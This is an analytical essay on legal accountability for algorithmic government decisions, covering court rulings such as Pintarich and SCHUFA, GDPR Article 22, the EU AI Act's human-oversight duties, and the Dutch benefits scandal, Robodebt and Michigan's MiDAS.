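Higher courts haven't adopted this approach, and some of their rulings weigh against it. In *Adams*, the Supreme Court held that a minister had to consider personally whether to detain Gerry Adams, the Irish republican politician, without trial. But it relied mainly on the wording of the statute and treated the seriousness of detention as a supporting reason. It also did not overrule *Skinner*, an older case about a device for testing drivers' breath for alcohol. The law required a minister to approve the device, but the court in that case held that the minister did not have to do so personally, even though an inaccurate device could get innocent motorists arrested. A breath tester is fairly similar to a risk score, since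 the error rate of each affects everyone it assesses.

Butler concludes that courts are unlikely to fix this and that Parliament may have to specify which design choices officials must keep. The diagnosis is convincing, but the remedy would work only if the officials understood those choices. A minister who approved a target label after a ten-minute briefing from the vendor would have formal authority over it but little real control, although it would at least be clear who was responsible.

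### Does a decision need a mind?

Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about 1.16 million Australian dollars, including about 335,000 in interest, which he asked the office to waive. In December 2014 an official keyed some information into a template, and a computer system generated and sent a letter that the official never read. According to the letter, the office agreed to accept a lump sum of $839,115.43, and this "payout figure" included interest. Pintarich used the letter to borrow the money from his bank and paid on time. The tax office later told him that the letter was a mistake and that he still owed most of the interest.

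In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), all three judges agreed that the natural reading of the letter was that the payment would settle the whole debt, but two of them held that nobody had decided to waive the interest. They reasoned that a decision under the statute needs "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" as well as an outward sign of it. The official had not yet considered the waiver, partly because he wrongly believed he had no authority to grant it. The Tax Institute (2018) reports that the High Court, Australia's highest court, refused to hear an appeal because the appeal had too little prospect of success.

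The third judge, Duncan Kerr, dissented. He accepted that decisions usually involve a mental process but thought this "may be rapidly becoming an artefact of the past", since several Australian departments already made decisions in bulk by computer. He would have asked whether the letter came from the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would take it for a decision. Otherwise, he warned, an agency could disown what it had sent by pointing to what its official had been thinking.

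The ruling is narrow because the majority did not consider a system designed to decide alone and accepted that its definition might not fit every legal issue. Legislatures can also avoid the problem, as Australia did with its Business Names Registration Act, which lets a computer program make decisions that count as the agency's own. But if a court applied the majority's definition to an automated system that no statute mentions, the system's output might not legally be a decision. People could then not rely on favorable results and might have trouble challenging unfavorable ones.

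Kerr's test seems better suited to automated decisions, because it doesn't depend on what an official was thinking, and there may be no official involved. Its drawback is that a faulty program could commit a tax office to thousands of waivers that nobody intended. However, Kerr pointed out that the law sometimes lets an agency redo a decision that contained a serious legal error. The tax office had chosen not to use that argument.

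*Algorithmic Decision-Making and Legality* (Bateman, 2019) argues from more general principles that lawyers should doubt that public bodies can automate statutory powers until automated systems meet the standards public law sets for using them. According to Bateman, public law assumes that someone can give clear reasons for using a statutory power, and by default it holds a politically and socially responsible human being answerable for that use.

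### How much discretion can a public body hand over?

Under Canadian law, an agency generally needs statutory authority to sub-delegate a decision. In *Discretion in the Automated Administrative State*, McCann (2023) argues that even with that authority, an agency should let an algorithm decide only where the legislature has left minimal discretion and the task can be written as separate rules that carry out the legislature's instructions. Issuing dog licenses in Vancouver qualifies, because any owner who supplies the required information and pays gets one, but deciding whether a particular dog has "a known propensity" to attack without provocation takes too much judgment to qualify.

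McCann defines discretion to include a duty to form an opinion about the particular case, with an open mind and for relevant reasons. He argues that an algorithm can't do this, because it either follows fixed instructions or adds some randomness, and neither amounts to forming an opinion. His objection therefore applies even to a system that perfectly reproduces the decisions of good officials.

This rules out nearly all learning systems as decision-makers. An agency has little need to learn rules from data when a task is simple enough for people to write them all out, and a task that isn't probably requires discretion. McCann would still let officials use such a system as a tool. He imagines an animal shelter whose software recommends whether to approve each adoption. An employee reads what the software has highlighted, skims the rest of the form for anything unusual, finds nothing and follows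 the recommendation. McCann counts this as exercising discretion, which seems generous, because the employee might simply be accepting the software's selection of what to look at closely rather than judging the application.

McCann adds that an agency should not force staff to use a tool unless the legislature has told it to, and should not set quotas that staff can meet only by relying on the tool. He bases this on Canadian cases about tribunals that held full meetings to keep their rulings consistent. Members could discuss a colleague's case, but the tribunal could not impose such meetings on the people who had to decide it. By analogy, whether the Allegheny County screeners' workload let them form their own view would matter more than whether they were free to disagree with a score.

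American scholars have defended a more permissive position. Coglianese's *A Framework for Governmental Use of Machine Learning*, a report for a federal body that studies administrative procedure, concludes that current federal doctrine does not categorically bar machine learning, even where it replaces human judgment. Much of its argument builds on Coglianese's earlier work with David Lehr. A summary of that work on the Oxford Law Blogs (2017) compares machine learning to the physical devices governments have long used for weighing and measuring, which are useful in the hands of responsible officials.

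Under American constitutional law, Congress may delegate the power to make rules only if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide the recipient, but the Supreme Court has accepted principles as vague as "public interest, convenience, and necessity". Coglianese points out that a learning system could never run on such a phrase, since it needs a mathematically precise objective. Congress rarely supplies one, so an agency or its vendor has to turn the vague phrase into a target label, and in doing so exercises much of the delegated power.

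The Supreme Court has been much more hostile to delegation to private parties, which it called "obnoxious" in 1936. Coglianese thinks the objection doesn't carry over to algorithms, even those that a private firm built, because private parties may pursue their own interests, while an algorithm optimizes the objective its operators give it. As Coglianese specifies, the argument holds only if the operators are accountable to the public and define the objective without self-interest. An agency that buys a finished product may not meet that condition, because its officials may never have seen the objective.

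Due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, requires American courts to weigh the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistaken decision and the government's costs. Coglianese expects learning systems to pass this test easily wherever they make fewer mistakes at lower cost. Agencies must also give reasons, which Coglianese thinks they can probably do by explaining the system's objective and showing that it works as designed. That would satisfy a judge who wants to know whether the system is sound, but a mother still would not know why her own score was high. The proposal to open the main design choices to public comment and hearings, as federal agencies already do with new regulations, is more useful because it would let outsiders object to a bad target label before it affected anyone.

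McCann and Coglianese agree about a score that informs a careful official. They disagree about full automation where a statute requires judgment. McCann would forbid it, while Coglianese would allow it if officials had properly set and tested the objective.

### Officials who cannot explain their own system

A French law of 2018 allowed public bodies to make some decisions about individuals entirely by algorithm. Its opponents argued that officials would give up their power to assess each person's situation, and that self-learning systems would in effect write their own rules. The Constitutional Council upheld the law in June 2018, reasoning that officials had not given up their power because the algorithm would apply rules and criteria that the responsible body had defined in advance.

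The Council relied on several safeguards. The body must state that it used an algorithm and, if the person asks, explain its main features. Anyone can appeal to the administration, which must reconsider the case without relying solely on the algorithm. The algorithm may not use sensitive data such as ethnic origin or health. If the body cannot disclose how the algorithm works without revealing a protected secret, it may not let the algorithm decide alone. In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin court let the judge use the score even though how it worked was a trade secret, but a judge still passed the sentence.

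The Council then added its own requirement that the responsible body understand and control the system, and any changes to it, well enough to explain to a person clearly and in detail how the system handled their case. A public body therefore may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the body's control and approval.

The ban on self-revision plainly excludes a system that updates itself after every case, but which other learning systems it excludes is unclear. A model like Allegheny's doesn't revise its rules while in use, but a training procedure found its weights, so whether officials "defined" them is debatable. Officials could at least print the weighted sum and show a parent which facts raised the score. With a very large model, they could freeze every weight and still be unable to explain one result in detail, so the duty to explain probably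 excludes more systems than the ban on self-revision does.

Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, set similar conditions in a 2019 ruling on school staffing. The education ministry had used an algorithm to assign teachers to vacant posts across the country, and the teachers did not know how it worked. AteneoWeb's *Algoritmi in ambito amministrativo* summarizes the court's three principles. People have a right to know that an automated process concerns them and to receive meaningful information about its logic. They have a right not to be subject to a decision with significant effects that is based on that process alone. The body responsible should also use suitable statistical methods and prevent discrimination.

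Contrary to McCann, the Italian court saw no reason in principle to limit algorithms to tasks without discretion. It required a person in the process who could check the automated result and confirm or reject it. Italy later wrote the three principles into its public procurement code.

An official who cannot explain a system can hardly satisfy either country's conditions for letting it decide. But these conditions are aimed mainly at systems that decide alone. *I sistemi di IA nella giurisprudenza* (Benelli, 2025) cites a ruling in which the Council of State distinguished algorithmic decisions from software that merely supports a human decision, and treated such software as an ordinary office aid. A public body could therefore try to avoid the stricter conditions by putting a person at the end of the process, however little that person does.

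### When the score is itself the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorizes the decision and protects the person's rights, or if the person has explicitly consented.

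The word "solely" seems to exempt any decision that a person signs. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered what happens when one company computes a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that estimates how likely people are to pay their debts. A woman the court calls OQ could not get a loan after SCHUFA sent a lender negative information about her. When she asked for her data, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods but, citing trade secrecy, refused to disclose which facts it had used and how much each counted. It added that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

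Article 22 applies to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has a significant effect. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, which SCHUFA's computers did automatically. The effect was significant because, as the referring German court had found, a bank refuses the loan in almost all cases where the score is too low. The court therefore held that the agency itself makes an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on its score.

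Part of the reasoning is that treating the score as the decision puts the duty to explain it on SCHUFA, the company able to do so. If only the bank had made a decision, OQ could not have demanded an explanation from SCHUFA. The bank would have owed her one but could not have given it, because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores.

The European court's judgment moves the legal decision to an earlier step in the chain, from the person who signs the refusal to the company that computes the score. In *New College London*, the British judges looked for whoever made the final decision, whereas the European court looked for the step that largely settles the result. Under the European approach, the person affected also doesn't have to prove what an official was thinking, which was so important in Pintarich's case.

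OQ's dispute involved private companies, but Article 22 also covers public bodies. The police and criminal courts mostly come under a separate EU directive, so the judgment does not apply directly to a system like VioGén. A welfare office can rarely claim that a decision is necessary for a contract, and people who need its help can hardly consent freely. The office will therefore usually need a law that authorizes the automated decision and sets out safeguards, including at least the right to have a person step in, to state one's case and to challenge the result. The legislature then has to decide whether to delegate, as it would under the older rule against sub-delegation.

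The court didn't define "strongly". Polish caseworkers accepted nearly all of their program's profiles, which would probably count. Allegheny's staff often refused preset investigations, so their case would be much harder to classify. Even a bank that nearly always follows the score could argue that its clerks would have refused the same applicants without SCHUFA. This matters less to the applicant, who is almost certain to be refused after a low score either way.

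The judgment also gives public bodies a reason to make human review real, because the ban does not cover a score unless reviewers draw strongly on it. The evidence is mixed on whether such review improves decisions.

### What the authorities have enforced

Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied the reasoning to a public body within weeks. The country's employment service had developed a program that estimated each jobseeker's chances of finding work, and its advisers were supposed to have the final say. Because the advisers' formal right to decide was not enough to settle the matter, the court sent the case back to a lower court in December 2023 to establish how far the estimate determined what they did.

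In another Austrian case, the European court explained what people can demand to know about an automated decision. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated credit check suggested that she could not afford it. In February 2025, in case C-203/22, the court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the credit agency had actually applied to her data. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. It might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

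The credit agency had invoked trade secrets. The court held that a company that does so must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. A public body in the EU that buys a scoring system should therefore make sure its contract lets it obtain such an explanation, because it may otherwise be required to give one that it doesn't have.

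Hamburg's data protection authority announced a fine of about 492,000 euros in September 2025 against a financial company whose computers had rejected several customers' credit card applications although their finances were good. The fine was for failing to explain the rejections properly when the customers asked, not for automating them. Failure to explain is probably the easier breach to prove, because an authority can read an inadequate letter, but it has to study how a bank's clerks work to show that they draw strongly on a score.

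In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR. The draft states when organizations may make automated decisions, replacing the current right not to be subject to them. It would also clarify that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. The European Parliament and the member states would have to approve the change. The new wording would help lenders more than public bodies, which would still need a law authorizing their decisions.

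### The duty to provide oversight

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, addresses the problem through the design of the system. It classifies certain systems as high-risk, including many that assess eligibility for public benefits, score people's credit or help select job applicants. Both the provider that develops such a system and the deployer that uses it have duties of human oversight.

Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

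This division makes sense because the vendor designs the screen and any explanations on it, while the city decides how much time its staff have. But reviewers who know about automation bias may still defer to the system. A public body could train its reviewers, give them an override button and record their signatures without finding out whether they catch any mistakes. The Act sets no minimum time per case and no minimum share of errors that reviewers must detect.

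The Act also exempts systems that perform only a narrow procedural task or prepare for a human assessment. The exemption never applies to a listed system that profiles people, even if a vendor describes the system's task as procedural or preparatory. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate things such as a person's health, reliability or behavior. Most of the scores that public bodies use to assess people involve profiling.

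Most of these duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. Most of those for stand-alone high-risk systems, which are not part of a regulated product such as a medical device, now apply from December 2, 2027. A system already in use by then is generally exempt unless its design changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even without such a change. A welfare office could therefore run an older system for more than two and a half years after an identical new one would have had to comply.

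### Britain, Canada and the United States

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU but has since replaced it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. A signature alone should therefore not be enough to count as meaningful involvement. But the Act also allows far more automation than before. It keeps strict limits mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, and otherwise permits automated decisions as long as people can learn about them, comment on them, contest them and get a person to intervene. This gives public bodies less reason to present an automated decision as a human one.

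Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires departments to assess each system's likely impact and assign it to one of four levels. The system may decide without direct human involvement at the lower two levels, but a person must make the final decision at the upper two. This rule is clear and easy to administer, but it focuses on the last step, as British courts do, and is therefore open to Butler's objection that the most important choices may come earlier. The directive does at least require departments to complete the assessment before the system goes into use, when they can still change the design.

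American federal agencies follow a memorandum that the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It treats a system as "high-impact" if its output is a "principal basis" for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. This standard resembles the European idea of drawing strongly on a score. Agencies must test such systems before using them, train the people who operate them and ensure appropriate human oversight, but an agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements for a particular system. The memorandum binds only federal agencies, so it does not cover Allegheny County's screening tool, Dane County's judges or most of the other American systems on which researchers have tested human review.

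## Who answers when the chain produces a wrong decision?

Most of these laws govern what an agency does before or while it uses a system. Once a system has made thousands of wrong decisions, courts and inquiries have to work out who was responsible and who should pay. The Netherlands, Australia and Michigan have each done this for a system that wrongly accused people of taking too much in benefits. Of the three systems, only the Dutch one learned its rule from data.

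| | Netherlands | Australia | Michigan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Childcare benefit | Social security | Unemployment insurance |
| In use | 2013–2019 | 2015–2019 | 2013–2015 |
| Kind of system | Learning system | Written rule | Written rules |
| Officials' part | Examined the cases the model picked | Mostly removed | Mostly removed |

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents much of the cost of childcare in advance and checks later whether they were entitled to it. To choose whom to check, its benefits department trained a model on past applications that had turned out to be correct or incorrect. Officials then examined the highest-scoring applications by hand. Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* found that these officials were not told why a score was high. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.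 The country's data protection authority ruled in 2020 that using this input was unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the tax authority 2.75 million euros.

The model only selected people for a check. Officials then made ruinous demands for repayment of a whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros, because a parent had left a small part of the childcare bill unpaid or could not document it. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, accepted full repayment as the correct reading of the statute until October 2019. Officials also chose some families without the model, including about 300 who used the same childminding agency. The government has recognized roughly 40,000 parents as victims, and it is unclear how many of them the model selected.

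Several people and institutions could have stopped this. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, wrote in a memo that the authority had acted unlawfully toward those 300 families and should compensate them, but her superiors did not act on it. That summer the national ombudsman also asked that the families be compensated, and the Council of State could have changed its reading of the law years earlier. Parliament was in a weak position to object because it had demanded tougher action on benefit fraud in 2013.

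In December 2020 a Dutch parliamentary committee published *Unprecedented Injustice*, which blamed the cabinet, parliament, the civil service and the courts. The cabinet resigned the next month, but Prime Minister Mark Rutte won the election that followed and stayed in office until 2024. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal case, partly because the state is immune from prosecution for official acts of this kind. Taxpayers owe a total of at least 1.2 billion euros in compensation, with each recognized parent entitled to at least 30,000.

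### Robodebt

Australians on benefits report their earnings every fortnight, while the tax office knows what they earned in a year. The Robodebt scheme divided the yearly figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income for each fortnight.

Suppose a woman is out of work for half the year and then earns 1,500 Australian dollars a fortnight for 13 fortnights. Her yearly income is $19,500, which averages to $750 a fortnight. The scheme would therefore conclude that she had hidden $750 in each of the 13 fortnights when she had no job. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above $100 (a simplified version of the real rule), her supposed debt is

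$$13 \times 0.5 \times (750-100) = \$4{,}225,$$

although she reported every dollar correctly.

Officials had sometimes used averages before, but normally also asked employers for the actual figures. The government dropped most of those checks to save money and left recipients to disprove the calculation, sometimes with payslips several years old. A Federal Court judge found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed at least $1.73 billion from about 433,000 people.

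Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging probably had no legal basis. A royal commission later found that the proposal put to the cabinet left this out. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals, ruled in several cases that debts based on averaging were unlawful. The government did not appeal, so the rulings stayed unpublished and other recipients could not rely on them. It kept using averages until late 2019, when it conceded a test case.

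The first Robodebt settlement mainly refunded or cancelled the debts. iTnews' *Gov offers another $475m compensation for Robodebt victims* values it at $1.8 billion, and the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* reports that it included $112 million in interest and legal costs. The claimants appealed in 2024 after the royal commission had uncovered new evidence, and the government agreed to pay another $475 million. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) puts the new settlement at $548.5 million, including legal and administrative costs. The court approved it on June 23, 2026. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 registered claimants will share the compensation, an average of $3,800 each, and that the scheme has cost the government more than $2.4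 billion.

The royal commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called Robodebt "neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the Attorney-General's Department's *Questions without notice*. In 2024 the public service commissioner found that twelve officials, including two former heads of department, had breached the code of conduct 97 times. The Federal Court of Australia's judgment approving the settlement, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), uses the phrase "ministerial incompetence" in its opening summary. But the claimants had also alleged misfeasance in public office, which roughly means knowingly or recklessly abusing an official power. Because the government settled, no court had to decide whether anyone had done that.

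### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency was deep in debt after the 2008 recession when it hired private companies to help build the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). A federal appeals court described how the system worked in its 2023 ruling in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute*, published on FindLaw. The fullest account is in a partial dissent, which draws on the trial court's review of the evidence.

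MiDAS also averaged incomes, over the 13 weeks of a quarter. Someone who drew benefits in January and earned $1,300 at a new job in March appeared to have earned $100 a week in January. The software then sent the person a questionnaire that did not contain the word "fraud". It asked why they had believed they were entitled to benefits and offered eight answers. The software treated anyone who chose "I needed the money", or who didn't reply within ten days, as guilty of fraud. It counted four other answers as honest mistakes, and only "Other" took the case out of the automatic process.

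The penalty was four times the benefit, plus interest. A person who had received $400 could owe $3,232 four years later: the $400, a $1,600 penalty and $1,232 in interest. Many people never saw the letters, because the software searched six years of records and sent them to old addresses. A state audit found that the agency missed over 90 percent of calls to the number on the letters.

Estimates of the damage vary. A review of 22,427 automatic findings reportedly found no fraud in 93 percent, though others have questioned that figure. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, reports that about 40,000 people were wrongly accused. In 2018 Robert Charette reported in *IEEE Spectrum* that the state had found errors in 85 percent of 40,195 fully automatic findings, and in 44 percent of another 22,589 in which a person played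 some part. Together these would make about 44,000 wrong findings.

Stephen Geskey, a senior adviser to the agency's director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, told her to abolish the rules that automatically turned people's answers into fraud findings. According to the dissenting judge, she refused, and Geskey then helped her defend the system to the federal government. Some judges who heard appeals objected that the agency was privately sending them its reasons for suspecting people, and the agency took those judges off fraud cases. It turned off the automatic findings in August 2015.

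The state refunded many people and in October 2022 announced a $20 million settlement of a class action. A court gave it final approval in January 2024. The class had only about 3,000 members, so the settlement averages roughly $6,700 per member before any fees. Members will recover more than their full losses, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants*. The judge who approved the settlement attributed the size of the class to limits set by the state's Supreme Court, according to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024).

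### How responsibility thins out

Four of the people accused in Michigan also sued three contractors and nineteen agency employees in federal court. The case shows how easily each party in a chain can blame another.

Two contractors, FAST Enterprises and CSG Government Solutions, told the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan that the plaintiffs' injuries could not fairly be traced to them. CSG argued that it had only managed the project while the agency set the rules. FAST argued that it had only supplied software, and that the agency had treated silence as fraud before FAST arrived. An agency manager testified that FAST employees helped draft the forms, but two other agency witnesses, including Moffett-Massey, testified that no contractor had any part in the wording.

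The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan found the companies so "entwined" with the agency that the plaintiffs could sue them for violating the Constitution, which normally binds only the government. Its *Opinion and Order Denying Motions for Reconsideration* (2022) notes that the companies' staff worked beside state employees, used state email addresses and reported to a state manager. The claims were still pending in June 2023. The ruling suggests that other agencies' vendors can take on some of a public body's legal duties by working closely with it.

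The officials fared better, although in 2019 the appeals court had rebuked them for blaming software that they were themselves "implementing, overseeing and continuing", as quoted in Sugar Law Center's *Seeking Accountability For Victims of Unemployment Insurance Fraud Scheme* (2019). Four years later the same court granted immunity to Moffett-Massey and Geskey, the last two officials in the case, because American officials are personally liable only if they violate "clearly established" rights. The evidence now showed that the four remaining plaintiffs did not lose money until months or years after the fraud finding, and that on paper they could have appealed in the meantime. No earlier case clearly forbade taking money in those circumstances. The majority agreed that the system was "difficult to defend as a matter of policy", but nobody had presented evidence linking these two officials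 to its other defects, such as the undelivered letters.

When a chain produces a wrong decision, people near the end can say that they applied what they were given, and people near the beginning can say that someone later would catch any mistake. Both statements can be true, and then nobody checks. This reflects what psychologists call diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to feel less responsible when others could also act.

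Loi and Spielkamp, whose example of a personnel officer with rating software appeared earlier, distinguish three ways in which delegation falls short of their ideal:

- **Distributed responsibility:** several people shaped the decision, so it is hard to say who should answer for it or face a penalty. The Michigan lawsuit is a clear example.
- **Induced acceptance:** people rely on a system because someone with different goals has left them little choice. An official whose managers measure success by the money recovered is in this position.
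- **Acceptance through ignorance:** people rely on a system without understanding it, as the Dutch officials did when they received a score without reasons.

The personnel officer was in all three situations at once, so her honest answer did not help the applicant. Loi and Spielkamp also argue that these situations can arise even when the model is simple enough to understand. Robodebt and MiDAS support their argument, since an accountant could have spotted the flaw in either system's averaging in a few minutes.

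### Does the last person take the blame?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. While a car's crumple zone protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator". The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, quotes this passage in its TechDispatch guidance, *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025).

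In one example from Detroit, police arrested a Black man after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to a suspect. Green (2022) recounts in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that all three companies behind the software blamed the officers. The police chief also blamed them, saying that the investigation had failed, not the facial recognition. The department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer, even though the chief had admitted that the software was wrong 96 percent of the time and the detective had not chosen to buy it.

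The chief was partly right. A tool that is usually wrong can still produce useful leads, and a detective who treats a lead as proof makes a serious mistake of his own. But a department that gives its detectives such a tool should expect that mistake and guard against it. In 2024 Detroit paid the man $300,000 and agreed that its police would no longer arrest anyone on a facial recognition match alone.

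The three benefit scandals fit less well. Official inquiries there mostly blamed ministers, senior officials and institutions, and junior staff received fairly little of the blame. In Australia and Michigan there was often no official at the end of the chain, only a claimant who hadn't kept a payslip or answered a letter. For years the agencies treated that as the claimant's fault. Blame may move back up the chain only when a scandal is large enough to prompt an inquiry, which one man's wrongful arrest would not normally do.

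### Green's case against human oversight rules

Green thinks laws requiring human oversight make this worse. He collected 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, fourteen emphasize that officials keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that none of these approaches has good evidence behind it, because people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong.

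Rules requiring human review also do harm if reviewers can't catch the errors, because an agency can answer complaints about a doubtful system by pointing to the person who checks it. Allegheny County, for example, wrote that its screening tool had "few, if any, unintended adverse effects" because workers were willing to use their own discretion. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, then called the result a mere "second opinion" when critics objected. Agencies and vendors can take credit for a system's successes and blame the reviewer for its failures.

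Green finds a similar problem in *Loomis*, the Wisconsin case about the secret risk score. The court allowed judges to consider the score, but defended its use partly on the grounds that the judge would have imposed the same sentence without it. A score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and Green thinks the court should have asked whether this one was good enough to justify changing them.

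Green's claim about evidence was stronger in 2022 than it is now, since later trials of human review have had mixed results, including one that probably reduced injuries to children. His claim about blame doesn't depend on those trials, because even an excellent reviewer could deflect blame from a system that an agency should never have bought. But he supports this claim mainly with examples. He doesn't show that agencies with oversight rules adopt worse systems than agencies without them, which would be hard to measure.

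### What a named person can still do

Defenders of human oversight can reply that the worst of these failures happened after agencies removed people from the process. An Australian official who phoned an employer would have learned that the woman in the example had no job for half the year. Charette's figures for Michigan also support this reply, with errors in 44 percent of the findings that involved a person and 85 percent of the fully automatic ones. Still, 44 percent is a terrible error rate, and a person's involvement may not explain the whole gap, because the two groups of cases probably differed in other ways.

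The better argument for a named official is less about accuracy than about discretion and appeals. Legislators can't foresee every situation, so someone has to be able to notice when a rule makes no sense for the person in front of them. Green accepts this and treats discretion as essential to many public decisions. An appeal also works better if someone can explain what they looked at and why. According to the dissenting judge in Michigan, claimants arrived at MiDAS appeals without knowing what they had supposedly done, because the agency's information was not available at the hearing.

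All three countries had appeals, however, and these did not stop the systems. Carney correctly identified the flaw in Robodebt in 2017, but his rulings helped only the people whose cases he heard. An agency can lose case after case and treat each loss as an exception. Many people never appeal. The four Michigan plaintiffs, for example, missed a 30-day deadline for protesting a decision they said they had not seen. A reviewer therefore needs enough information and authority to correct the individual case, and a way to force the agency to examine the rule when the same mistake recurs.

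### Making the agency justify itself first

Green proposes institutional oversight instead, which requires an agency to justify a system before using it. In the first stage, the agency must explain in writing why an algorithm is appropriate for the decision. Green would ban some uses outright, including police facial recognition. For the rest, whether an algorithm is appropriate depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is.

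| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Untrustworthy algorithm** | Mainly people; algorithm only if research shows a benefit | People only |
| **Trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly the algorithm | Mainly people; algorithm only if research shows a benefit |

Fraud belongs in the right-hand column of Green's table because it requires intent. Even the judges who gave the Michigan officials immunity thought it made no sense to let a program decide what a claimant had intended. Given MiDAS's error rate, following the table would have meant leaving fraud findings entirely to people.

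If people are to oversee the algorithm, the agency must also show beforehand that they can. Green suggests quick laboratory experiments with ordinary volunteers, then experiments with the officials who will do the job, and monitoring once the system is in use. In the second stage of the proposal, the agency publishes its report, which the public or an elected body must approve. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar rule for surveillance technology. City departments may not use it until the city council has discussed and approved it at a public meeting.

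This would probably have stopped MiDAS. Anyone who read the questionnaire alongside its scoring rules would have seen that saying you needed money counted as a confession of fraud. It might well have stopped Robodebt too, though the first stage alone would not have been enough, because Australian officials did write a justification for the cabinet and it omitted the legal problem. Publication would have shown the averaging method to welfare lawyers, who quickly recognized the flaw once they saw it.

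The Dutch case is harder. A published report would have revealed that the model used nationality, and somebody would probably have sued. But parliament wanted a crackdown in 2013 and might have approved most of the rest. Democratic review works less well when the majority is angry at the people the system will affect.

The proposal is also one-sided, because an agency must gather evidence before it adds an algorithm but not to keep a poor human procedure. Green notes that rejecting an algorithm doesn't have to mean keeping things as they are. Still, an understaffed agency may find it easiest to do nothing, which would do little to help people its officials treat badly.

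### Remedies proposed since

The European Data Protection Supervisor's guidance accepts much of Green's diagnosis. It lists assumptions about oversight that it considers flawed, including that operators have the authority to decide and that explanations improve their judgment. It calls oversight "meaningful" only if it improves the decisions, so a reviewer's signature alone is not enough. It also tells organizations to give reviewers enough time and not to use them as scapegoats when a system fails. Unlike Green, it focuses on the person who monitors the system in operation and leaves open who should decide whether to have the system at all. The guidance is advisory and disclaims any legal interpretation.

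Its practical suggestions include audits, sampling and feedback from the people affected. Sampling takes little work and would have exposed the problem in Michigan. Suppose that half of the fraud findings were wrong, the least that the plaintiffs alleged, and that an official had thoroughly investigated 20 of them chosen at random. The chance of finding no mistake would have been $0.5^{20}$, or about one in a million. Even if only 10 percent had been wrong, a sample of 50 would have missed the problem just 0.5 percent of the time. The Michigan agency could have learned much the same by answering its phones, but such checks help only if officials want to find mistakes.

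Ignacio Cofone, who developed the error profiles with Strandburg, argues that institutions must be able to defend their own reasoning. An institution can't meet that duty by pointing to a clerk who followed the score. Michigan would have failed this test, because lawyers found that neither the agency nor the state could offer evidence for its accusations, as Carr reports. *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2021) describes how Arkansas failed it. The state replaced nurses' assessments of disabled people with an algorithm, which cut one amputee's care because he had no "foot problems". Officials admitted in court that they didn't know how the system worked, and the court ordered them to stop using it. Calo and Citron argue that legislatures give agencies power because agencies are supposed to have expertise, so an agency that automates its decisions without understanding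 them weakens the case for giving it that power.

A duty to defend a system's reasoning has to require more than an explanation. The Australian government could have explained exactly how it calculated any Robodebt, but it could not have shown that the calculation was lawful, and for years it avoided having to try by not appealing the rulings it lost. The duty would work best if the agency had to meet it at the start and again after each serious legal loss, without waiting for a claimant with a good lawyer.

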